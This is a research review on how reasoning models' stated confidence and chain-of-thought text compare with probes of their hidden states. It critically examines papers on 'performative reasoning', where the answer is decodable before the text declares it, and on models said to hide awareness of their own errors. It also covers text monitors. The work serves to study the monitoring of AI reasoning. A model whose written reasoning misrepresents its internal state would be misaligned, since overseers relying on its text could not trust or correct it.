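A text monitor can answer yes or no to the question of whether a trace has declared an answer. It can also predict the answer, which gives a finer score. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, had GPT-4o-mini list all the candidate answers in a full trace, then read the reasoning and predict which one the model would give. They took the probability p of each option and computed the entropy:

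H = −Σ p log p

If the monitor gives 47 a probability of 0.9 and 53 a probability of 0.1, H is 0.33. If it gives each 0.5, H is 0.69. Low entropy means the text makes the model's choice easy to predict.

A trace that settles on a wrong answer can also have low entropy, so this measure is closer to an answer probe than to a correctness probe. A monitor that looks only for declared answers will miss those that are only implied. A monitor's own knowledge may also bias its result. Podolak and Verma told GPT-4o-mini not to give its own answer, but their list of options always included the correct one, so the monitor might favour it on an easy trivia question even if the trace is vague. Boppana and colleagues compare a text monitor with an answer probe to find reasoning that continues after the model has settled on an answer, as the next section describes.

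### Stated confidence with and without reasoning

Podolak and Verma asked where a model's stated confidence comes from. One hypothesis is that the model reads out a latent belief about its answer, in which case the stated confidence should be informative even without reasoning. The other is that the model has to sample its own answers by writing out alternatives and then summarizing how they compared. The stated confidence should then become more informative as the reasoning trace gets longer.

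The researchers gave DeepSeek R1-32B (the R1-Distill-Qwen-32B of the previous section) 270 open questions, about half on facts and half on mathematics. They cut the reasoning off at a fixed budget, or added "Wait" if the model stopped too soon. For comparison, they computed semantic entropy, which doesn't require the model to state its confidence. The model answered each question ten times without reasoning, GPT-4o-mini grouped the answers by meaning, and the score was the entropy of the group sizes.

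| Questions | Confidence score | Tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Stated, no reasoning | 15 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| All | Stated, short reasoning | 223 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| All | Semantic entropy | 218 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Facts | Stated, no reasoning | 16 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Facts | Stated, short reasoning | 223 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Facts | Semantic entropy | 177 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | Stated, no reasoning | 15 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
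| Mathematics | Stated, short reasoning | 222 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Semantic entropy | 241 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Without reasoning, the stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones over all questions. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning, its AUROC reached 0.80, mainly because the average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80% while confidence in correct ones stayed near 95%. The factual questions give the clearest evidence, because short reasoning raised the AUROC there from 0.66 to 0.84 while hardly changing the accuracy.

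Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no latent confidence to read out, but their own results are evidence against the strong form of this claim. They computed semantic entropy from ten answers that the model gave without reasoning, so the spread of those answers depends only on probabilities that the model computes from the question. That spread had an AUROC of 0.88, so the information was present before any reasoning, but the model could not express it as a number. Podolak and Verma did not train a probe, which would have tested this directly. Kumaran and colleagues did find an internal state behind the stated confidence of other models.

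Podolak and Verma also use the text monitor to argue that nearly all of the signal is in the text. With 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the monitor's entropy had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the model's stated confidence. But the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they often ordered the questions differently. The instructions also told the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and the paper's sample trace includes remarks about being "pretty confident". The monitor may have relied on such remarks more than on the alternatives the model considered.

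Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) report a compatible result on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with counterparts that do not reason at length, on six sets of questions, and had each model choose one of ten confidence classes. The reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration and ranking in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The main tables print identical results for QwQ and Qwen3, two of the reasoning models, which looks like a copying error, but leaving one out would still give 27 of 30. The improvement can be mostly in calibration. On trivia questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a much lower ECE than its counterpart (0.042 against 0.129) but only a slightly higher AUROC (0.782 against 0.769).

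Yoon and colleagues also interrupted the traces at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence rating. The reasoning models' ratings generally improved along the trace, while those of the non-reasoning models showed no consistent trend. Adding "Wait" to a finished trace did not reliably help further. This fits Podolak and Verma's finding that much of the improvement came within the first few hundred tokens. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when Yoon and colleagues gave them three sample traces to imitate, so the way a model reasons seems to matter apart from its training.

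They then edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked for a new confidence rating. Removing the hedges raised the ECE on trivia questions from 0.042 to 0.109, but it also raised the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. The model now almost always chose 95% or 65%, and this crude split separated right from wrong answers well. Removing the alternatives and the backtracking did more harm, raising the ECE to 0.161 and lowering the AUROC to 0.734. But that edit kept only the text that supported the final answer, so it also deleted the evidence against it. The edits show that the stated confidence depends partly on the wording of the trace before it, including the number of hedges.

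### Effects of wording and context

Scoring a phrase such as "unlikely" requires a table that converts words to numbers, and readers differ on what those numbers should be. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers from 0 to 100. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did in 20 older studies, but rated most of them somewhat higher. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagree with each other about that word. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which its meaning ranged from 17% to 89%.

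Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a random number, asked for a matching phrase, and in a separate query asked what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four smaller models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, had average errors above 25, the error they would get by always answering 50. Many probe studies use models of about this size, so phrases may be a poor way to elicit confidence from the models in those studies. But the test used single words without a reasoning trace, and a model may be more consistent when it describes its confidence in its own answer.

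Irrelevant context can raise the confidence a model reports, even when the reasoning trace stays the same. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) took traces that Qwen3-32B had written for MATH problems, cut off the last 64 tokens and inserted a request for one of ten confidence classes. They then repeated this with irrelevant text before the problem. With the problem alone, 62.0% of the traces got the top class, "almost certain". The share rose to 68.0% after 128 tokens of Shakespeare, 90.4% after 16,000 tokens, and 78.4% after an unrelated earlier problem in the same conversation. When they kept only the first half of each trace, the share rose from 38.0% to 57.8% with the long insertion.

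The effect is smaller in terms of probability than these shares suggest. The model nearly always chose one of the two top classes, which have midpoints of 0.85 and 0.95, so a rise in the top class's share from 62.0% to 90.4% moves average confidence only from about 0.91 to 0.94. But a rule that acts only on top ratings would behave very differently in the two contexts. Rodionov and colleagues did not measure calibration, so we do not know which context gave more accurate ratings.

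Irrelevant text also made the model use "maybe" and "wait" less often. When the model rewrote the last 64 tokens of the same traces, "maybe" appeared in 23% of them with the problem alone and in 9% after the long insertion, and "wait" fell from 11% to 5%. Part of the drop occurred because the model finished its reasoning in 46% of the traces after the insertion, up from 21%, which left less room for such words.

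### Conditions for a fair comparison

Comparing hidden confidence with verbalized certainty requires two scores from the same point in the trace. Suppose a probe gives the answer 47 a probability of 0.7 when it first appears, and the model states 90% at the end. The model may have checked the answer in between, so both scores may be reasonable. Researchers can avoid this mismatch by interrupting the trace where the probe reads it and asking the model for its confidence there. The probe should read the hidden state before the question is inserted, and the text before the problem should stay the same, given what Rodionov and colleagues found. For word counts, researchers have to use a stretch of text that ends at the same token.

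Both scores must also concern the same proposition. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) applies this rule to stated confidence and token probabilities, requiring both scores and the correctness label to refer to the same answer from the model. The comparison with semantic entropy in the table above does not meet this condition, because the method that samples ten answers often settles on a different answer from the one the model gives after reasoning. The same mistake is easy to make with probes. If researchers interrupt the model after an intermediate answer of 53 and it now prefers 47, its stated 90% confidence refers to 47. They should compare it with a probe score for 47 or ask the model about 53 by name. A text monitor's report that the model has declared 53 in its trace describes the model's choice, so they should compare it with an answer probe.

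Comparing the scores requires either a common scale or a measure that uses only their ranking, such as AUROC. But AUROC gives ties half credit, which puts a model that repeats the same few numbers at a disadvantage. For the ten answers in the first section, the probe had an AUROC of 0.92. If the model states 95% for answers A to H and 85% for I and J, then of the 25 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, 10 are in the right order and 15 are ties. Its AUROC is therefore 17.5/25, or 0.70. Some of the gap between 0.70 and 0.92 may come from the coarse numbers alone, and an expected digit score could break the ties.

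The probe has an advantage in calibration because its scale is fitted to labelled answers, often thousands, while the stated number usually isn't fitted to any. Researchers who want to compare the two by expected calibration error (ECE) should first rescale the stated number using the same labelled answers.

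## Settled on an answer while the text still deliberates

A reasoning model's text can still read as deliberation after its final answer can be decoded from hidden states with high confidence. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, and they say in a summary of their paper that the term is not meant to accuse the models of deception. They measured how often it happens by comparing a probe that predicts the final answer with a monitor that checks the text for a declared answer.

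The study mainly covers two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). The questions come from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad benchmark that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Every question has four options, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Below, a prediction usually counts as accurate if it matches the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

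### Three ways to predict the final answer

The attention probe reads the hidden states of all tokens up to the current point, from one layer. It gives each token a weight and then averages the tokens' votes for the four options:

αₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

z = Σₜ αₜ V hₜ

Here hₜ is the hidden state of token t, and q is a list of learned weights that determines how much each token counts. V has four rows of learned weights, one per option, so V hₜ gives the token's scores for A, B, C and D. A softmax turns the pooled scores z into probabilities.

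Suppose a prefix has three tokens, for which q·h is 0, 3 and 0. The second token gets a weight of 0.91 and the others about 0.045 each. If the second token's score is 4 for B and 0 for the other options, and the other two tokens' scores are all 0, the pooled score for B is 3.64 and the probe gives B a probability of 0.93. A linear probe on the third token alone has a score of 0 for every option, so it gives each a probability of 0.25.

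Boppana and colleagues' explanation for why single-token probes failed is roughly that a model does not seem to carry its final answer in the hidden state of every token. The information sits at particular tokens, and a probe has to look back to find it. They trained the attention probe on random prefixes of R1's traces and tested it on 528 other MMLU-Redux questions. At the best layer, it predicted the final answer 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in a trace and then over questions, compared with 31.9% for the linear probe. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, an earlier forum post, describes a similar failure with Gemma-3 27B on two-option questions. Linear probes for the correct answer stayed near chance until about the last 40 tokens of traces that averaged 260 tokens, and the post suggested using a probe with attention instead.

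The linear probe might do somewhat better with its own tuning, since Boppana and colleagues gave it the settings that had worked best for the attention probe. These settings matter a great deal, as an attention probe with a learning rate 100 times lower scored only 25.5%. A probe that pools across tokens can also keep using an informative early token for the rest of the trace, so a steady 95% does not show that each new hidden state supports the answer.

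The attention probe might be working out the answers itself. Boppana and colleagues checked for this by training one on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. This result is weak evidence, because no probe trained on random labels could predict real answers. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) provide better evidence in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They trained the same kind of probe on Qwen3-8B. On 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it was following the model's choice.

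To force an answer, Boppana and colleagues cut the trace after a given paragraph, close the reasoning section and begin the answer for the model, so that the next token should be a letter. They then convert the model's scores for the four letters into probabilities. This method needs no training and uses every layer, but it makes the model answer at a point where it normally wouldn't. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the model was answering from whatever it was working on at that moment. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports a similar pattern in addition problems, where forced answers got much worse after the first few steps of reasoning and recovered near the end. The paper warns that this drop doesn't necessarily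 mean the model lost an answer it had, because a half-finished sum in the text can bias it toward a partial result.

The text monitor is Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reads the question, the options and the trace so far, and predicts which answer the model will choose. Under its instructions, it must not solve the question and should treat discussion of the options as neutral. It should reply "N/A" unless the text clearly leans toward an answer, and prefer that reply to an early guess.

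### How large the gap is

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predict the final answer well from the start of the trace, and the monitor reaches similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three start less accurate and improve together. Boppana and colleagues summarize this in a performativity rate, the average difference between the slope of the probe's accuracy and that of the monitor's. They fit a quadratic curve and take the slopes at every 5% of the trace. Forced answering can replace the probe in this calculation.

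| Model | Questions | Probe vs. monitor | Forced answering vs. monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

An average slope depends mostly on where a curve starts and ends, so the rate is roughly how much more the monitor's accuracy rises than the probe's over the whole trace. If the probe goes from 0.80 to 0.95 and the monitor from 0.35 to 0.92, their rises are 0.15 and 0.57, so the rate is 0.42, the amount by which the gap narrows. A rate near zero doesn't rule out a gap. If the probe went from 0.5 to 0.9 and the monitor from 0.1 to 0.5, the rate would be zero even though the monitor was 40 points behind throughout.

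This matters for R1 on GPQA-Diamond, where the rate of 0.012 is the main evidence for genuine reasoning. Boppana and colleagues describe all three methods as starting around chance there, but they report in their appendix that the probe and forced answering were both wrong in about 40% of cases at the start of reasoning. At least one of them was therefore right in about 60% of cases, compared with 44% for two independent random guesses. So some information about the final answer was already available on hard questions, though much less than on MMLU-Redux.

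GPT-OSS fits the split between easy and hard questions less well. Its rate on GPQA-Diamond is 0.227, about half its rate on MMLU-Redux but 19 times R1's rate on GPQA-Diamond. Forced answering, which needs no probe transfer, gives a similar rate of 0.185, so a poor probe is unlikely to explain the gap between the models, even though GPT-OSS's probe transferred badly from MMLU-Redux (its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond averaged only 51%, against 68% for R1's). GPT-OSS also writes fewer reasoning steps, which makes its curves noisier, and the paper gives no margins of error for the rates. Still, the safest reading is that the rate depends on question difficulty in both models and also differs between them.

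The choice of model mattered even more in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, where it made more difference than the choice of problems. The paper uses forced answering to find the sentence after which the final answer stabilizes. Across four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems, this sentence came 13 to 23% of the way through the traces of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, and 43 to 68% of the way through those of a smaller GPT-OSS model. But the paper excludes every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which are the cases where Boppana and colleagues would expect the most performative text, so the two results can both be true.

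Tests by other groups support early decoding in some models. Using the full-prefix attention probe on Qwen3-8B, Han and colleagues predicted the final answer about 40 points more accurately than always guessing the most common letter, even before the trace had mentioned any option by letter. They did not find an early signal in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where a quarter of the way through the trace their probe was right 29.4% of the time, against 26.7% for the most common letter. But the probe used on this model covered only the last 64 tokens, so it may have missed earlier information. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* uses a different measure of when a model settles, across nine models and seven benchmarks. On average, this internal measure and the explicit answer agreed on 61.9% of steps.

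Boppana and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on MMLU-Redux. The best probe's average accuracy is 55% for the R1-Distill model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for the one with 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion, 73% for 32 billion, and 88% for R1. For the smallest model, the probe starts near chance and improves mainly in the second half of the trace. The early gap between probe and monitor is also smaller for smaller models. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the same questions are harder for a small model, which has to reason more to reach an answer.

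That is plausible, but a worse probe would also make the gap smaller. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the probes failed at most layers, possibly because training was unstable. The R1-Distill models differ from R1 in training as well as size. R1's gap starts larger but closes faster than the smaller models' gaps.

### Two traces from R1

In the first of two examples, the model answers a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" meant. Right after the prompt, the probe gives option B more than 90% confidence. The model then writes that it needs to "recall the term" and goes through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence does not change.

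The other question is about what a print statement outputs in Python 3. The probe first favors B, which would be right in Python 2, and reaches 90% after the text has gone through the options. At step 38 the text turns to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switch to another option. Boppana and colleagues present this as genuine reasoning.

But until step 38, the second trace looked much like the first, with the probe confident while the model was still checking its answer in the text. Reasoning counts as performative only if the probe correctly predicts the final answer, which nobody can know until the trace ends. If the model had considered Python 3 and kept B, the check would have counted as performative. This labeling makes a check seem real only when it changes the answer, even if the model does the same work when it confirms one.

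### Backtracking in confident traces

The word "wait" would be poor evidence of uncertainty if a model wrote it just as often when its answer was never in doubt. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark three kinds of inflection point: explicit corrections, new insights that change the direction, and reconsiderations, where the text questions earlier reasoning. Corrections and reconsiderations both count as backtracking here. They classed a trace as highly confident if the probe stayed at 90% or more throughout, as it did in 215 of R1's 522 traces on MMLU-Redux.

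Inflection points are about twice as common in less confident traces. These contain 0.045 inflection points per step, compared with 0.020 in confident traces, and reconsiderations account for about three quarters of each figure. For GPT-OSS, the rates are 0.096 and 0.053.

This evidence does not support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. R1's overall rate is 0.038 inflection points per step, which implies that the confident traces contain about 28% of all steps and 15% of all inflection points. The other 85% of inflection points are in less confident traces, but those traces also contain about 72% of the steps. The less confident group also includes traces without large shifts, such as one where the probe's confidence stays at 85% throughout.

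The twofold difference could come from difficulty alone. A hard question may both lower the probe's confidence and prompt more re-checking, without any particular "wait" corresponding to a change in the hidden states. Boppana and colleagues therefore looked at timing. They counted a shift whenever the probability of the top answer changed by 0.2 between two steps, and compared the ten steps after a shift with stretches that had none. Reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a shift in R1's MMLU-Redux traces, but not in its GPQA-Diamond traces. The paper's results for GPT-OSS are inconsistent. According to the main text, inflection points tend to come before shifts. According to an appendix, reconsiderations are more likely after a shift on MMLU-Redux (59% against 35%), while inflection points are less likely after one on GPQA-Diamond. The pattern also changes with other window lengths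 and thresholds. Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable local relationship, so one can infer something about the whole trace from a "wait", but little about the probe's output at that moment.

### Does early decoding show that the reasoning is a performance?

An answer that a probe can decode early may be only a first guess. Suppose a model's first guess is right on 85% of easy questions and its full reasoning is right on 95%. Even if the reasoning didn't depend on the guess, both would be right about 81% of the time, so a probe that detected only the guess would predict the final answer at least that often. If the guess were right on 40% of hard questions and the reasoning on 75%, the two would agree only about 35% of the time (assuming that errors are spread evenly over the wrong options). The contrast between easy and hard questions could therefore arise even if the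 model always worked out its answer from scratch.

Rerunning the model from an early point doesn't show whether it had already settled on an answer there. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* points out that if the model always picks its most likely next token, it reproduces the trace it has already written. With random sampling, a model that reasons reliably would reach the same answer most of the time anyway. A better test is to change either the early state or the later text and see which one the answer follows.

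*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* includes a small test on ten addition problems that two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model can answer correctly without reasoning. When given a complete trace that leads to a wrong answer, one version gives the wrong answer on all ten problems and the other on seven. This shows that written reasoning can override an answer that was available from the start, although the test used short arithmetic problems and deliberately chosen bad traces.

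*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* instead altered numbers in traces by the smaller GPT-OSS model on AIME 2025. When the paper changed 20% of the numbers in the text after the answer had stabilized, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When it changed 20% of the numbers in the earlier text and removed the later text, the model kept its answer in only 61%. With 50% of the numbers changed, the figures were 72% and 27%. These results are good evidence that the earlier text matters more, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the later text has little to no influence, since changing half the numbers in it still changed 28% of the answers. The test also favours that claim, because the model could still read the intact early text when the later text was altered, but had no later text to read when the early text was altered.

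*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses linear probes to decode a model's final answer before the chain of thought begins. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction can make the model switch answers, so an early signal can help determine the outcome. This result doesn't show how often the reasoning would correct a wrong first guess if the hidden states were left alone.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) concludes the opposite about its own models, that they do use their reasoning. It measured the probability of the final answer after each tenth of the trace, and in nearly all the models that probability rose toward the end. But these are averages over many questions, and an average could also rise if some traces settle on an answer immediately and others settle late.

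The monitor's option to abstain also affects the size of the gap. Suppose that early in 100 traces the probe predicts the final answer correctly in 80, while the monitor replies "N/A" in 70 and is right in 27 of the other 30. If abstentions count as misses, the monitor's accuracy is 27% and the gap is 53 points, although 90% of the answers it gives are right. Allowing abstention makes sense because Gemini could otherwise solve many of the easy questions itself and guess what R1 would say. But the probe has to name an option even when it barely favors one, while the monitor has to abstain until the text gives a clear sign. A fairer comparison would also let the probe abstain below some confidence threshold.

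An "N/A" is also weak evidence that the text expresses doubt. It is the right reply whether the text says "I'm not sure about this one" or simply describes option A. The gap therefore shows only that the text has not yet given an answer. To show that the text sounds less certain than the hidden states suggest, researchers would also have to measure hedging or ask for a confidence rating at the same point.

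Some of the extra text may be verification. Boppana and colleagues accept that a model judged only on accuracy might have good reason to keep going when it is already confident. When they stopped R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux and used the probe's answer, they lost about 3% of the original accuracy, though some of that loss may be the probe's own error. *First Try Matters* (2025) measures the benefit of checking after the first written answer. Averaged over eight models, the text after that answer takes up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, and improves accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These gains don't reflect sound checks that confirm a correct answer, because those leave accuracy unchanged.

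Other results make habit a better explanation for much of this text. *First Try Matters* found more reflection on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what one would expect if models checked where errors were likely. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that checking after an answer mostly repeated earlier reasoning and corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, all through changes in formatting. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reflections that merely reaffirmed a correct answer tended to start with less confident words than other reflections. This is close to the mismatch that Boppana and colleagues describe, but it rests on only 20 such reflections. All three papers concern text that follows a written answer, whereas much performative reasoning comes before one.

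The model may also write out its deliberation to help a reader or to follow instructions. Explaining why A, C and D are wrong helps a reader check the choice of B, even if the model could have named B at once. Boppana and colleagues told both models to analyze each question step by step before answering, and they ran GPT-OSS at high reasoning effort, so a model that goes through the options is doing what the user asked. "I need to recall the term" is harder to justify this way, because the probe suggests that the model has already recalled it. A version of the experiment that allowed an immediate answer would show how much of the text is due to the prompt.

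### Reasoning models as uncooperative speakers

Boppana and colleagues explain the pattern with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Grice held that cooperative speakers say what they have evidence for (quality), stay relevant (relation), give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), and express it clearly (manner). A listener who assumes that a speaker is following these maxims will take one who is still comparing options to be undecided. Boppana and colleagues argue that a text monitor relies on the same assumption, but that reasoning models are not trained to follow the maxims.

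Training mainly rewards a correct final answer. Relevant and well-supported text helps the model reach one, so the reward indirectly favours quality and relation. It does little to encourage brevity or stating an answer as soon as the model has one. This would explain why traces usually stay on topic and are seldom plainly false, yet run long and state their answers late. On hard questions the model reaches its answer late, so less of the trace falls between reaching the answer and stating it. Boppana and colleagues acknowledge that this account is weaker at explaining cases where a model invents a justification for an answer it reached for other reasons.

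The account also predicts that the monitor would catch up with the probe sooner if the reward penalized length or favoured traces that let a reader tell the answer early. Boppana and colleagues studied finished models whose training differed in many ways, so their results cannot test this prediction.

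## Signs of error inside while the text sounds sure

A model can state full confidence in an answer that a probe of its hidden states rates as very likely wrong. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues give an example in which Qwen2.5-3B has to work out how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each produce 5 litres a day. The model correctly calculates 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7 and answers 7,800. It rates its confidence at 5 out of 5, while the probe puts the probability of an error at 0.932. The paper's results support the claim that, in one small model, hidden states predict errors in mathematics better than stated confidence does. That claim is narrower than the paper's conclusion that models detect their own errors and conceal them.

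### How well the probe ranks answers

Yuan and colleagues had the model solve problems from MATH in numbered steps. Using 100 problems, they trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of each trace to predict whether the answer was wrong. They then compared it with other scores on 200 new problems.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.953 |
| Self-consistency (agreement among five sampled answers) | 0.823 |
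| P(True) (probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer) | 0.721 |
| Direction found in hidden states without labels | 0.718 |
| Probability of the generated text | 0.676 |
| Stated confidence, 1 to 5 | 0.674 |

The average stated confidence was 4.87 for correct answers and 4.55 for wrong ones. Its AUROC of 0.674 is well above chance, although Yuan and colleagues call the averages nearly identical and describe stated confidence as uninformative. If the model only ever answered 4 or 5, these averages would mean that it gave a 5 to 87% of its correct answers and 55% of its wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.66. The model is overconfident when it is wrong, but an answer rated 4 is still more likely to be wrong than one rated 5.

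The probe's lead is large, but it is less general than the abstract suggests. Yuan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.9 for five of nine models, using cross-validation on the same 100 training problems they used to choose the best layer. They tested five of the nine models on the 200 new problems, and only Qwen2.5-3B stayed above 0.9. The other four scored between 0.724 and 0.852, the lowest being Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had reached 0.918 in cross-validation. They also write that the signal is concentrated 70 to 85% of the way through the layers, but the best layer falls in that range for only three of the nine models.

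Unfinished traces may have made errors easier to detect. The traces had a limit of 512 tokens (1,024 in some runs), and a trace that stopped before its answer would presumably count as wrong. Its last token would usually fall in the middle of a calculation, which a probe could recognize without judging the mathematics. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many traces were unfinished. But the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved only 33% of the problems, against 65% for the 14-billion-parameter one, so something other than ability probably caused many of its failures. It also had the highest AUROC, at 0.977.

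The signal nearly disappears when the subject changes. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a new probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.63 in cross-validation but only 0.54 on new questions. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless describe this result as confirmation that the signal extends to commonsense reasoning.

They also checked whether the probe was only recognizing hard problems. They sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong answers to the same problem. The paper's text gives effect sizes (the difference between the two average scores, divided by their typical spread) of 0.55 to 0.83, but its table lists 0.55, 0.63, 0.13 and 0.69 for four models. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the 0.55 for Qwen2.5-3B corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. So the probe seems to detect something about the particular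 attempt, but much less than 0.953 would suggest. The Qwen2.5-3B estimate comes from 18 problems with both right and wrong answers, and is about the same as the within-question AUROC that Xi and colleagues measured in two reasoning models.

### The first step and the "concealment gap"

If hidden states contain a warning that the text lacks, a classifier trained on the text should do worse than a probe. Yuan and colleagues test this at the end of the first step. They define the concealment gap as the probe's AUROC minus the text classifier's:

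0.787 − 0.590 = 0.197

Researchers conclude that the model's internal state indicates from the first step whether its reasoning will succeed, and that a reader could not tell this from the text.

The text classifier is too weak to support that conclusion. It counts words, giving more weight to those that are rare in other traces, and ignores their order. It therefore can't tell a correct calculation from an incorrect one that uses the same words and numbers. In the cow example, a word count would miss that the text multiplies by 30 to get a weekly total, a mistake any careful reader would find. Simple text features nearly matched the probe of Subhnil and colleagues, so a better text classifier might close much of the gap here too.

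The two classifiers also receive different information. The hidden state at the end of the first step depends on both the question and the step, while the text classifier receives only the step. Part of the gap could therefore come from the question, which the user can read. A fairer test would also give the text classifier the question.

The sample is also small. The 0.787 comes from 89 traces and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.634 to 0.840. (The table with the text classifier lists 200 cases beside the same 0.787, so it is unclear whether both classifiers were given the same traces.) The claim that the first step captures 98% of the full trace's performance comes from dividing 0.787 by 0.800, the result for full traces in this small sample. Dividing by the headline figure of 0.953 would give 83%.

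Even a perfect prediction at the first step wouldn't mean that the model had detected an error. The first step of the milk problem is correct, so a probe that gave a warning there would be forecasting a later mistake, perhaps because the model often gets that kind of problem wrong.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that Yuan and colleagues controlled for difficulty only on full traces, and tests how well difficulty alone predicts correctness. For each of 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1, he predicted whether it was correct from the model's other attempts at the same problem, usually just one. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.873 without using the trace or the wording of the question. He also repeated David's experiment with another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems but was at chance (0.496) among attempts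 at the same problem.

Bulut did not test Yuan and colleagues' probe, and a full first step is longer than four tokens. But *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) also found little early signal. Features from the first two steps had an average AUROC of 0.63, slightly below the 0.649 from counting the steps, while features from the end of the trace reached 0.83.

### The "unfaithful region"

Yuan and colleagues call a trace unfaithful if the model rates its confidence at 4 or 5 and the probe gives an error probability above 0.5. By this definition, 65% of the wrong traces are unfaithful. The percentage depends heavily on the two cut-offs, as ten invented wrong traces show:

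| Stated confidence | Probe's error probability for each trace |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.90 |

Under Yuan and colleagues' rule, seven of the ten are unfaithful. The number falls to four if only a rating of 5 counts as confident, and also to four if the error probability has to exceed 0.75 instead. With both changes, it falls to three. The model and the probe are the same in every case.

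Neither cut-off has a strong justification. The wrong traces have an average rating of 4.55, so most of them meet the first condition. The 65% is therefore mainly the share of errors that the probe catches with a cut-off of 0.5. About 47% of this model's answers are wrong, so a probe that had learned nothing would give every trace an error probability of about 0.47, just below that cut-off. This makes a score of 0.55 very weak evidence of an error. Yuan and colleagues also don't report how well calibrated the probe is.

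They also don't report how many correct traces fall in the region. Nearly all correct traces have a high rating, so any that the probe mistakenly flags would also count as unfaithful. Without that number, we can't tell how often a trace in the region is wrong.

### The same mismatch in reasoning models

Only one of the nine models that Yuan and colleagues tested, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a reasoning model. For that model, the probe's AUROC was 0.852 on new problems and 0.686 after the first step, but the within-problem control failed. Only 14 problems had both right and wrong answers, and on those the wrong answers got slightly lower error scores than the right ones (effect size −0.30, p = 0.447). This is too little data to rule out a real signal, but the 0.852 could come entirely from differences between problems.

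Yuan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reinforcement learning does not close the gap. But this model learned from R1's traces, so the result does not directly test reinforcement learning. They also don't report the model's stated confidence, so we don't know whether it sounded sure of its wrong answers.

Xi and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared a probe with stated confidence in two reasoning models on the same factual questions. For Qwen3-14B on the trivia collection, the ECE was 0.178 for stated confidence and 0.015 for the probe. On SimpleQA-Verified, where the model got only about 7% of the answers right, the figures were 0.661 and 0.075. The probe did better on every measure of calibration and ranking, in both models and on all four sets of questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that linear probes beat stated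 confidence in three domains, and that the probes were better calibrated after the model had written its solution than before.

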